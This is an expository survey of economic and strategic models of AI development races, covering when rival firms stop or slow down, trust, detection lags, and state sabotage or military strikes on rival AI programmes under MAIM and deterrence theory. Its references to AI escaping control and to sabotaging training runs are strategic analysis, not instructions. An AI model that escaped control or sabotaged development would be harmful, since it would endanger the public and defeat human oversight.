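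A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue as long as development raises its profits at a rate above the hazard rate. If profits are growing by 30 percent a year, the firm continues when the hazard rate is 20 percent a year and stops once it passes 30 percent. The danger doesn't cancel out here because the firm can end it by stopping.

Suppose first that each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and that both know that both are rational. The upper limit of the race is then the point where two level firms would each stop if they expected the other to go no further. A firm that reaches this point can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and want to stop too. The race also has a lower limit, because the last firm to stop goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started.

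In one of the paper's examples, each year of development makes the market 30 percent more valuable, and the more advanced firm gets a larger share. For equally advanced firms, the chance to take customers from each other adds another 50 percentage points, so profits grow at a rate of 80 percent a year. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, reaching 80 percent at the upper limit of about 3.5 years. The lower limit is about 1.9 years. If the firms always split the market equally, both limits fall to about one year.

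Greater danger shortens this race. If the hazard rate is twice as high throughout, the upper limit falls to 1.7 years and the lower limit to 0.9. But firms that eventually stop may still take enormous risks. In the original example, two firms that go to the upper limit have a 78 percent chance of causing a disaster on the way. Doubling the hazard rate lowers that chance to 63 percent, because the firms stop much sooner. Society as a whole would want them to stop earlier than they do, because they consider only their own profits.

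#### Slow detection

Stopping is harder if rivals don't notice it immediately. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the rival's work in the meantime keeps everyone at risk.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a more dangerous technology. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 25 percent a year. The hazard rate is 100 percent a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year. If both stop, each gets 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 times its current annual profit. If one firm stops and its rival never notices, the firm that stops gets 0.74 times its current annual profit.

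Both firms would like to stop immediately, but racing forever can be an equilibrium if the average detection lag is more than 15 years. At exactly 15 years, a firm that stops has only about a 6 percent chance of being noticed before a disaster. That chance is just enough to make stopping worthwhile, because peace is worth much more than the race.

With a shorter detection lag, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. But each would prefer to stop second, since it could get further ahead in the meantime. Both therefore delay stopping, and when detection is fast, the delay is about as long as the lag.

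#### Trust

A firm may also doubt that its rival will ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or a type that races forever whatever happens. A firm's trust in its rival is the probability it assigns to the rival being rational. There are three zones of trust, and the numbers below are for the same example with an average detection lag of two years.

- Below about 9 percent trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
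- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment, but racing forever is also an equilibrium. Neither firm is willing to stop first.
- Above about 17 percent, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival would otherwise be likely to race forever. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but at 50 percent trust the chance of this is at most about 4 percent.

These levels of trust are low because the technology is so dangerous that racing is worth very little. With a hazard rate of 60 percent, the same formulas give no middle zone, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless trust exceeds about 38 percent. A moderately dangerous technology can therefore be harder to stop than an extremely dangerous one.

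Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. It protects a firm that stops first, but it also gives a firm less to lose by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. At about 8 percent trust, rational firms can stop together if the average detection lag is more than 2.3 years. If the lag is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for proof, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first. Outside evaluators at AI companies might therefore do little good if the companies distrust each other deeply and the evaluators report slowly.

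These results depend on the strong assumptions that a firm can't restart development and that existing systems are harmless once development ends. If firms could restart, they would have to maintain an agreement, which is harder than making one.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. Firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the hazard rate rises or stays constant as the firm gets further ahead, and pausing removes the danger only once safety research catches up.

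When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because a firm gains more from growth than it loses in risk. When the hazard is intermediate, both are equilibria. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at full speed forever is not, because a firm would slow down even if its rival didn't.

When safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the intermediate range of hazards runs from 0.5 to 1. In the paper's example, with a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level get 0.40 each if both keep pace with safety and 0.34 each if both race. But a firm with a slight lead does worse if it slows down alone. It gets 0.340 if it waits for a racing rival to catch up and then races again, and 0.345 if it races throughout.

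Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. If safety advances at 90 percent of the firms' top speed, the intermediate range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.9 is easily enough to rule out permanent racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can see each other's systems only after deployment, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may survive only if the gap between development and deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms could therefore benefit from letting outside evaluators report on unreleased systems, because in their model the reports expose a breach early enough for the rival to respond. In Tan's model and the older ones, such news could start a sprint.

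In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition shortens the most dangerous period, which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

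| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximizes the laboratories' joint profits, so it leaves out the harm to everyone else. Under this rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. A racing laboratory waits only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 because each wants to win the prize.

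Gan's figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure the real race. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capabilities, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and competition for the prize explains less of the gap.

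One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06 percent limit alone, the others reduce their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and in theory all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and Gan leaves out the foreign rivals who would also benefit from the published discoveries.

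*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study market structure. According to Gan's summary, dividing a fixed amount of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each laboratory brings its own computing power, so adding one also increases the industry's total computing power.

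### Whether the incentives form a race

Most of these models assume that developers face the incentives of an arms race. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued that they may not. An ordinary arms race gives the winner power over the loser, but a developer that wins an AI race may be destroyed by its own system. If so, a developer's best choice could be to slow down even if its rivals do not.

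In the RAND table, the first country to accelerate creates all the danger, and the second adds none. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if a second accelerating country raised the risk further. If each country that accelerated added a cost of 25, accelerating alone would yield 55, compared with 60 if both held back. Joining a rival that had already accelerated would yield 10, compared with 15 for holding back. Each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did, so there would be no race. Fudenberg and Koh's high-hazard case also rules out permanent racing.

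How much danger a second racer adds depends on why AI systems might fail. If each new system carries its own risk of escaping control, two careless developers are much more dangerous than one. If every developer lacks the same knowledge, the first careless one may cause a catastrophe whatever the second does, so the second has little reason to hold back. Tan's model is closer to the second case.

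Grace's objection also depends on the rivals agreeing about the danger, as the countries in the RAND model do. If they disagree, one optimistic government can start a race even when the others are pessimistic. Suppose, in the original table, that one government puts *c* at 10 and the other at 50. The first accelerates whatever the other does. The second would have preferred mutual restraint, but it then accelerates too, because it will bear *c* either way.

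The models also differ on what safety work achieves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety research favours pacing, because it lets firms grow faster without taking risks. In Gan's model, racing laboratories partly cancel the benefit. If each has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, they raise the share for capabilities from 50 to 75 percent and use less to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the same safety requirement would bring it down to 4 percent under a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to reduce risk without slowing the race, because it requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

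## Analyses of attacking a rival's AI programme

In most of the models above, a developer can respond to a rival only by speeding up, cutting corners or stopping. A government could also slow the rival down by force. Analysts who study this option usually start from the theory of preventive war.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states don't instead agree on a settlement that reflects their relative strength. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

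Another answer is that states misjudge each other's strength, partly because each has reasons to bluff. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to conflict between people and AI systems. Goldstein expects such misjudgements to be especially likely there because AI capabilities are hard to measure, a difficulty governments also face when they assess each other's AI programmes.

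To see how the commitment problem works, suppose that states A and B will share benefits worth 100, of which 20 arrive before B finishes building AGI and 80 arrive afterwards. If they fight now, A has a 60 percent chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 to the war. War is therefore worth 50 to A and 30 to B. An equal split would give each side 50, which is as much as A expects from fighting and more than B expects.

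But once B has AGI, A would have no chance of winning a war, so B could keep all of the later 80. The most A can get from peace is the first 20, so it attacks. B would be willing to promise A 30 of the later benefits to prevent the attack, because B would still end up with 50. A doesn't believe the promise, because B would have no reason to keep it once B had AGI.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that this kind of war requires a shift in power that is both large and fast. If 60 of the 100 arrived before B finished, B could give A 50 of that 60 in advance, and A would have no reason to fight. A would also stay at peace if it could still count on 30 of the later benefits, or if it would lose more than 40 by fighting.

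AGI might not shift power quickly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always succeed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to absorb AGI widely. A rival that believed this would think it had more time to negotiate or catch up.

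### Attacking on suspicion

In the example, A knows that B's programme exists and that it will succeed. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that if A could see everything, there might be no programme to attack. B gets 50 from an equal split if it has no programme, while an open programme would provoke a war that leaves B with 30. B would therefore not start one.

A secret programme is more tempting to B. If it succeeded, B would get 10 of the early benefits and all 80 of the later ones, so trying is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above two in three. A knows this and may attack because it suspects a programme, and its suspicion will sometimes be wrong. Debs and Monteiro give the 2003 US invasion of Iraq as an example.

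In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe considered a state that sees its rival's progress imperfectly. The state can tolerate a programme that is probably far from success, but it has more reason to attack as its estimate of the programme's progress rises.

In this example, attacking is A's better choice only if B's programme has more than about a 21 percent chance of success. Attacking is worth 50 to A. If the programme failed, A would keep its 60 percent chance of winning a later war and could insist on 38 of the later benefits. Adding the first 20 would make peace worth 58 to A, compared with 20 if the programme succeeded.

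These calculations assume that war settles the matter permanently. An attack on a data centre might only delay the rival's programme, which would make the attack less valuable. It might also do much less harm than a war, or it might start one.

### How red lines move earlier

A state that wants to stop a rival before it succeeds must decide what would show that success is near. The decisive step might be a new algorithm, or an AI system that can do most of the work of designing its successor, and outsiders might not see either one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because the important progress is in data, private code and computing clusters. Brundage doubts that signs visible from outside could alone show whether a cluster is doing civilian or military work.

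Planners are therefore likely to rely on what they can see. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, and recommends that the US government track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to observe than algorithms, but they appear earlier, and harmless programmes need them too.

Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 large computing projects, five of which are bids for a decisive advantage. All five might buy very large numbers of chips, but so might 30 of the others. A state that attacked on this evidence would hit six harmless projects for every dangerous one. A later sign, such as a sudden jump in a rival's ability to break into computer networks, might appear in four of the dangerous projects and only two of the others, but by then it might be too late to act.

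Defences can also bring the red line forward. Mueller lists ways to protect an AI programme, including hiding facilities, hardening them and spreading the work over several sites. An attacker has to strike before these measures are complete, which may be long before the AI is finished. If a state announces that it will attack any cluster above a certain size, its rival has a reason to divide its chips among smaller sites. The state may then have to watch for earlier signs, such as the construction of power stations.

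Early evidence is weak, which keeps the red line from moving back indefinitely. A state that sees only a large chip purchase should put the chance of a dangerous bid at one in seven, about 14 percent, which is below the 21 percent needed to justify war in the example. Covert sabotage might still seem worthwhile because it risks much less. As Mueller points out, if an attack has almost no downside, a state has little reason not to try it even when it will probably fail.

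### From covert sabotage to missiles

The best-known proposal for using such attacks as a deterrent is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

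Analyses of attacking a rival's AI programme give two reasons why a state would interfere. The rival might use superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to overpower everyone else. It might also lose control of the superintelligence, which could endanger everyone, including the rival itself.

The attacks escalate in stages. A state begins by spying on its rival's projects. It can then sabotage them covertly, for example by using hackers or insiders to spoil the training of a model. Next, it openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and then it attacks the data centres physically. Finally, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

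Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this escalation ladder known, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and exploring inspections that would make some attacks unnecessary. If MAIM works as intended, states don't attempt a bid for dominance because they expect it to fail.

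The CNAS report discusses a similar range of attacks, but it is more cautious than much of the press coverage suggests. It makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive, contrary to the claim by Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, that it assumes AGI is inevitable. The report explores what would follow if AGI were imminent or already existed, and divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, or both do.

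In a passage Wilkins quotes, Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the systems of a rival with AGI by infiltrating its facilities or by cyberattack, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. TechRadar reports that Stokes thinks the United States "should" attempt sabotage, whereas Wilkins writes "could".

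CNAS recommends that the US government run an exercise to explore when and how it could keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China on AI. But Stokes treats military strikes as a serious possibility, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

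Even contingency planning can alarm the country it concerns. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also objected that if a country can label any supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat, none of them is safe. This objection describes the problem of early red lines from the point of view of the country under threat. TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres, since Stokes's reasoning about laggards could apply to either country.

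### Whether the threat would deter anyone

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. A state with nuclear missiles hidden in submarines can wait until it has been attacked to respond, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to. It therefore has the same incentive to strike early that hidden submarines were meant to remove.

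Michael Mazarr, Karl Mueller and Iskander Rehman of RAND have also argued that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three, gives two of their reasons: neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

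The argument about targets is stronger against bombing than against sabotage. A saboteur could spoil one important training run without hitting hundreds of places, although the victim could repeat the run. Physical attacks can also cause disruption without destroying everything. TechRadar notes that Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centres in 2026 knocked some US military capabilities offline. But those data centres were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and hitting a few sites there is far easier than disabling an industry spread across the United States or China.

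Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics that deterrence does not require a perfectly clear red line or perfect intelligence. This is plausible, since a government might abandon a bid for dominance if it thought there was a fair chance of sabotage. But unclear red lines and imperfect intelligence also make a state more likely to attack a programme that was not a bid for dominance.

If states lose little by sabotaging a rival, they may also do it routinely instead of keeping it as a threat. Suppose two states have equal chances of winning an AI race worth 100, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 5. A state that sabotages alone raises its chance of winning to 70 percent and expects 65. If both do it, their chances are equal again, and each expects 45. Each state does better by sabotaging, whether or not the other does, even though each would expect 50 if neither did.

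A shared danger could change this. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games, then adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or AI with goals its developers did not intend. Root concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the sabotage example, suppose that sabotage by either state made an accident more likely, lowering each state's expected payoff by more than 15. Each would then hold back if it expected the other to do the same but, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, not if it expected the other to sabotage.

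### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

A state has much less reason to attack a rival's AI programme if its own nuclear weapons will still protect it after the rival builds superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Governments can disconnect their weapons' control systems from outside networks. Even an exotic attack, such as one using tiny drones to block missile launchers, might leave dozens of warheads usable.

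Fearon gives the fullest version of this case in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. In his view, nuclear weapons transformed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country whose economy grew enormously because of AGI could not safely conquer it either.

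One way AGI could end this protection is by enabling a first strike that destroys all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. This would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack might disable the enemy's communications, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

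The other way is a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks this would be even harder, because the enemy could respond with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or bombs smuggled into the country in advance. States that feared losing their deterrent would have many countermeasures, some of which wouldn't require AGI.

Nuclear weapons also change what a stronger army can achieve. Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He says a nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which states bid by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. In the example of states A and B, if A's nuclear weapons let it keep at least 30 of the later benefits, it would have no reason to attack B's programme. If B had nuclear weapons, A could also expect more harm from attacking.

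Fearon rejects arguments that assume AGI could do anything physically possible. If it did have such power, no one could defend against it, and people couldn't trust even their own government with it. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AGI research, including one's own. Anyone who wants to race for AGI has to assume that its powers have limits, and those limits make a rival's success less frightening.

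The argument doesn't cover every reason for attacking. Fearon takes no position on AI systems that threaten people on their own, and a nuclear arsenal would not protect a state from a rival's system that had escaped control. He also accepts that AGI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to work. He thinks that a planned attack would remain unlikely, but that states might start a dangerous arms race to restore their deterrents, or attack out of mutual fear in a crisis. Leaders may not share his confidence. Brundage warns in the same collection that a state could feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear weapons.

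### Who would be most likely to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) suggest that the country that is ahead may be the greater danger, although discussions of preventive attack usually focus on the country that is behind. They set out the variables that create pressure for preventive action and apply them to three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

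Bargaining theory suggests some reasons for the difference. A country trying to prevent a monopoly does not know whether its rival will succeed or what AGI would let the rival do, while a country that already has AGI knows what it would lose by sharing it. If AGI has improved its armed forces, that country may also expect to win a war more easily and with smaller losses than before. Its advantage will not last, so, like any declining power, it has a reason to act soon.

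The country that is behind often has better options than an attack. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and then make better use of it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company. If China planned to copy American work, it would want to spy on American laboratories but would lose by destroying them. Chinese developers already benefit from following closely behind American ones, which fits this strategy.

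Burdette and Demelash make a judgement about scenarios and don't estimate how often such wars would happen. Their finding suggests that MAIM addresses only part of the problem. Sabotage by countries that are behind might stop a monopoly from forming, but if one formed anyway, the most dangerous period could come just before a second country caught up, and a deterrent would then have to restrain the leader.

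### Making an attack less tempting

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three approaches a state can take to discourage a preventive attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the other side. The first approach, defence, does not depend on the rival believing a promise or a threat, but it is expensive, and it slows AI development if researchers have to work under tight security. It may also achieve little if it leaves some weak points, because the attacker can choose where to strike.

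Threatening retaliation is credible against an open missile attack but works less well against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible, or even that sabotage occurred. The easiest attacks to carry out are therefore among the hardest to deter by punishment. The third approach includes agreements to share technology, which would give the lagging country some of the later benefits. Such an agreement still faces the commitment problem unless that country receives its share before its rival becomes much stronger.

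A state can also prepare to live with a rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

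In the example, a state that prepares well can count on more of the later benefits even if its rival gets AGI first. If it can count on at least 30, it no longer gains by attacking, and it doesn't need to trust its rival's promises or know exactly how close the rival is to AGI. But some defences would be hard to prepare against capabilities that don't exist yet, and a rival might mistake the preparations for plans to attack.

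Clearer rules could reduce mistaken attacks. Brundage would reserve the threat of military action for extreme cases, such as a country that violates agreed safety standards and creates a clear and imminent danger. Lesser violations would bring lesser penalties, such as restrictions on chips or trade, and the rules would specify in advance what triggers each one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies adopt common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Either change would give governments better evidence to monitor than chip purchases, but would do little about a country that refused to take part.

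Kreps favours shortening the ambiguous period before AGI, in which states have to guess. She compares it to the years between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises. She suggests that once AGI exists, governments could use it to predict how a crisis might escalate and how an adversary would interpret their actions. Rivals could use common methods in their separate national systems to reach similar forecasts without sharing secrets.

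Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments can see roughly how capable their rivals' systems are and how much computing power is used to train them. She suggests they could verify this by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. But she acknowledges that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret, and that China might prefer secrecy. If development is fast and secret, governments have less time to guess but also less time to correct their mistakes.

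Bargaining theory gives another reason for caution about speed. In Powell's theory, rapid shifts in power are associated with war because the rising country has less time to compensate its rival beforehand. Fearon thinks AGI would threaten nuclear-armed states much less than many people fear, but he also considers it plausible that a shorter path to AGI would cause more panic. Kreps expected in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the uncertain period will be short whether or not anyone tries to shorten it, and making progress visible matters more than speeding it up.

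## Why a threat already under way looks worse than a future one

A government that can't see inside a rival's AI programme has to consider that the rival may already have succeeded. People often find this more alarming than the same success next year, as with the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb and the American reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Some of the extra alarm is reasonable. But people also misjudge past and future threats, and some of these errors increase the alarm while others reduce it.

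### Sound reasons for more alarm

A rival that has already begun has a head start. Suppose two AI programmes would each take 24 months. A state that starts today will finish eight months after a rival that began eight months ago, but eight months before one that begins eight months from now. The head start matters less if the follower can copy the leader, as Chinese developers do through distillation.

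A rival that has completed its programme may be able to deter an attack, so the pressure to attack is greatest shortly before the programme succeeds.

A rival that is already committed is also harder to dissuade. If a programme would cost a government 80 and bring it 100, then before work starts the government should accept any offer above 20 to give it up. Once the government has spent 60, finishing costs only another 20, so it should hold out for more than 80. This is why agents in a commitment race want to bind themselves before their rivals can influence them.

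A future threat leaves more options open. A state can negotiate, strengthen its defences or collect more intelligence, and the threat may never appear.

These reasons depend on whether the rival has passed a point after which some response no longer works, not on whether something happened in the past. A programme that began last year but is still easy to stop should cause less alarm than one that will begin next month and be unstoppable from the first day.

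### The chance that it has already happened

Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance each month of crossing some threshold, such as building an AI system that can do most of the work of designing its successor. Suppose also that the detection lag, the time between the crossing and others learning of it, is six months. If no news has arrived, the rival had not crossed the threshold six months ago. The chance that it has not crossed since is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74 percent, which leaves a 26 percent chance that it has already crossed undetected.

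| Detection lag | Chance that the rival has already crossed unseen |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% |
| 3 months | 14% |
| 6 months | 26% |
| 12 months | 46% |

A lag in news about a rival can make it better for a developer to release earlier. Suppose a developer could release a system today or keep testing it. Another month of testing gains the developer 1 unit of value if the rival has not crossed the threshold, but loses it 3 if the rival has, because the rival pulls ahead in the meantime. Testing is therefore worthwhile only while the chance that the rival has crossed is below 25 percent. If news of a crossing takes three months to arrive, the developer keeps testing. If it takes six, the developer releases today, even though the rival has probably not crossed. If news arrived immediately, the developer could test until it heard that the rival had crossed, which would take 20 months on average.

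The rival can do the same calculation and cut its own tests short. If cutting them short raises its monthly chance of crossing from 5 to 10 percent, even a three-month lag leaves a 27 percent chance that the rival has already crossed, and the first developer stops testing too.

Inspection reverses the effect if it confirms that the rival has not crossed. The chance that the rival has crossed then drops to zero and takes more than five months to climb back to 25 percent. With an inspection every three months, it never rises above 14 percent, so the developer can keep testing. But news that the rival was getting close might make matters worse, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. If an inspector's report raised the monthly chance of crossing to 15 percent, the developer would stop testing within two months.

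A lack of news can also be reassuring. Suppose an intelligence agency thinks a rival is equally likely to have no serious programme or to have one with the 5 percent monthly chance of crossing. If a crossing takes six months to detect, the agency should put the chance of an unseen crossing at 13 percent after the first six months. After two years without news, that chance should fall to about 7.5 percent, because a serious programme would probably have been detected by then. An agency that treats the lack of news as proof of good concealment will instead grow more alarmed.

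A rival that has not yet crossed has the same 26 percent chance of doing so in the next six months. There may be a sound reason to fear the possible past crossing more, such as the loss of a chance to negotiate, but without one the difference in fear is psychological.

### How people judge past and future threats

A programme already under way usually has a name, a site and perhaps some satellite photographs, so it comes to mind easily. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people use ease of recall to judge how common something is. They played people recorded lists of names. One list, for example, mixed 19 famous women with 20 less famous men. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A well-known rival programme may seem likelier to succeed for a similar reason,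 although the experiment did not test threats.

Past events don't always come to mind more easily than possible future ones. A detailed scenario about a future AI system can be more vivid than a dull report about an existing one.

People also treat a risk differently if they learn about it from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of the participants who read these odds, 36 percent took the gamble. Others could learn the odds only by pressing buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, and 72 percent of them took it. Most had drawn only a few samples, and someone who samples that gamble seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss.

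A company that has released many models without a disaster is in much the same position as the people pressing buttons. Its experience may make a rare catastrophe seem less likely than a written risk assessment would. An accident could make the company overestimate the risk instead.

#### Stronger feelings about the future

In five experiments reported in *Looking forward, looking back* (2007), Leaf Van Boven and Laurence Ashworth found that people described more intense emotions when anticipating an event than when remembering one. The events included Thanksgiving, annoying noises, menstruation and an imaginary ski holiday. Participants also said they imagined future events more fully, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

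*A Wrinkle in Time* (Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson, 2008) found a similar pattern with money. When people named fair pay for doing five hours of data entry, the average was $125.04 for work a month in the future and $62.20 for the same work a month in the past (described in Fernandes, *Is the future more valuable than the past?*, 2018). In another experiment, people awarded an accident victim 42 percent more for suffering still to come than for suffering already past. The timing made little difference when a stranger did the data entry, and none when each person answered for both past and future. People seem to have thought that the two should be worth the same.

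The evidence for this difference in value is weak, however. *Unsuccessful replications and extensions of Temporal Value Asymmetry in monetary valuation* (El Habibi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports close repeats of two of the 2008 experiments and one from a related paper on moral judgement, none of which reproduced the original result. In *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events* (Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate, 2022), people chose between past and future payments of the same size, equally far from the present. They preferred the future payment when it was large and near, but the past one when it was small and distant.

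The difference in emotion has replicated better. *Looking forward, looking back*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2025 study by Chin and Feldman that reproduced the result for menstruation but only partly for Thanksgiving and the ski holiday.

Laboratory studies may also understate how much timing matters in ordinary life, because experimenters usually hold certainty and control constant so that only the timing differs. *The Prioritization of Prospection* (Caruso, Maglio and Van Boven, 2025) explains the findings by people's assumptions about time, including that the past is more certain than the future. CU Boulder's *Hindsight may be 20/20, but people feel more strongly about the future* (2025) adds that people see the future as easier to control. Outside the laboratory, someone facing a presentation doesn't know how it will go, and their anxiety falls quickly once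 it is over.

#### A programme with a past start and a future harm

These experiments compare past events with future ones. A rival's AI programme that has begun but not succeeded fits neither group, because it started in the past but the harm people fear from it is in the future. If people feel more strongly about future events, this should add to their fear of such a programme. CU Boulder also notes that people feel more strongly about an event three days ahead than one three weeks ahead. A programme already under way is usually closer to success than one that has not begun, so nearness could explain much of the alarm.

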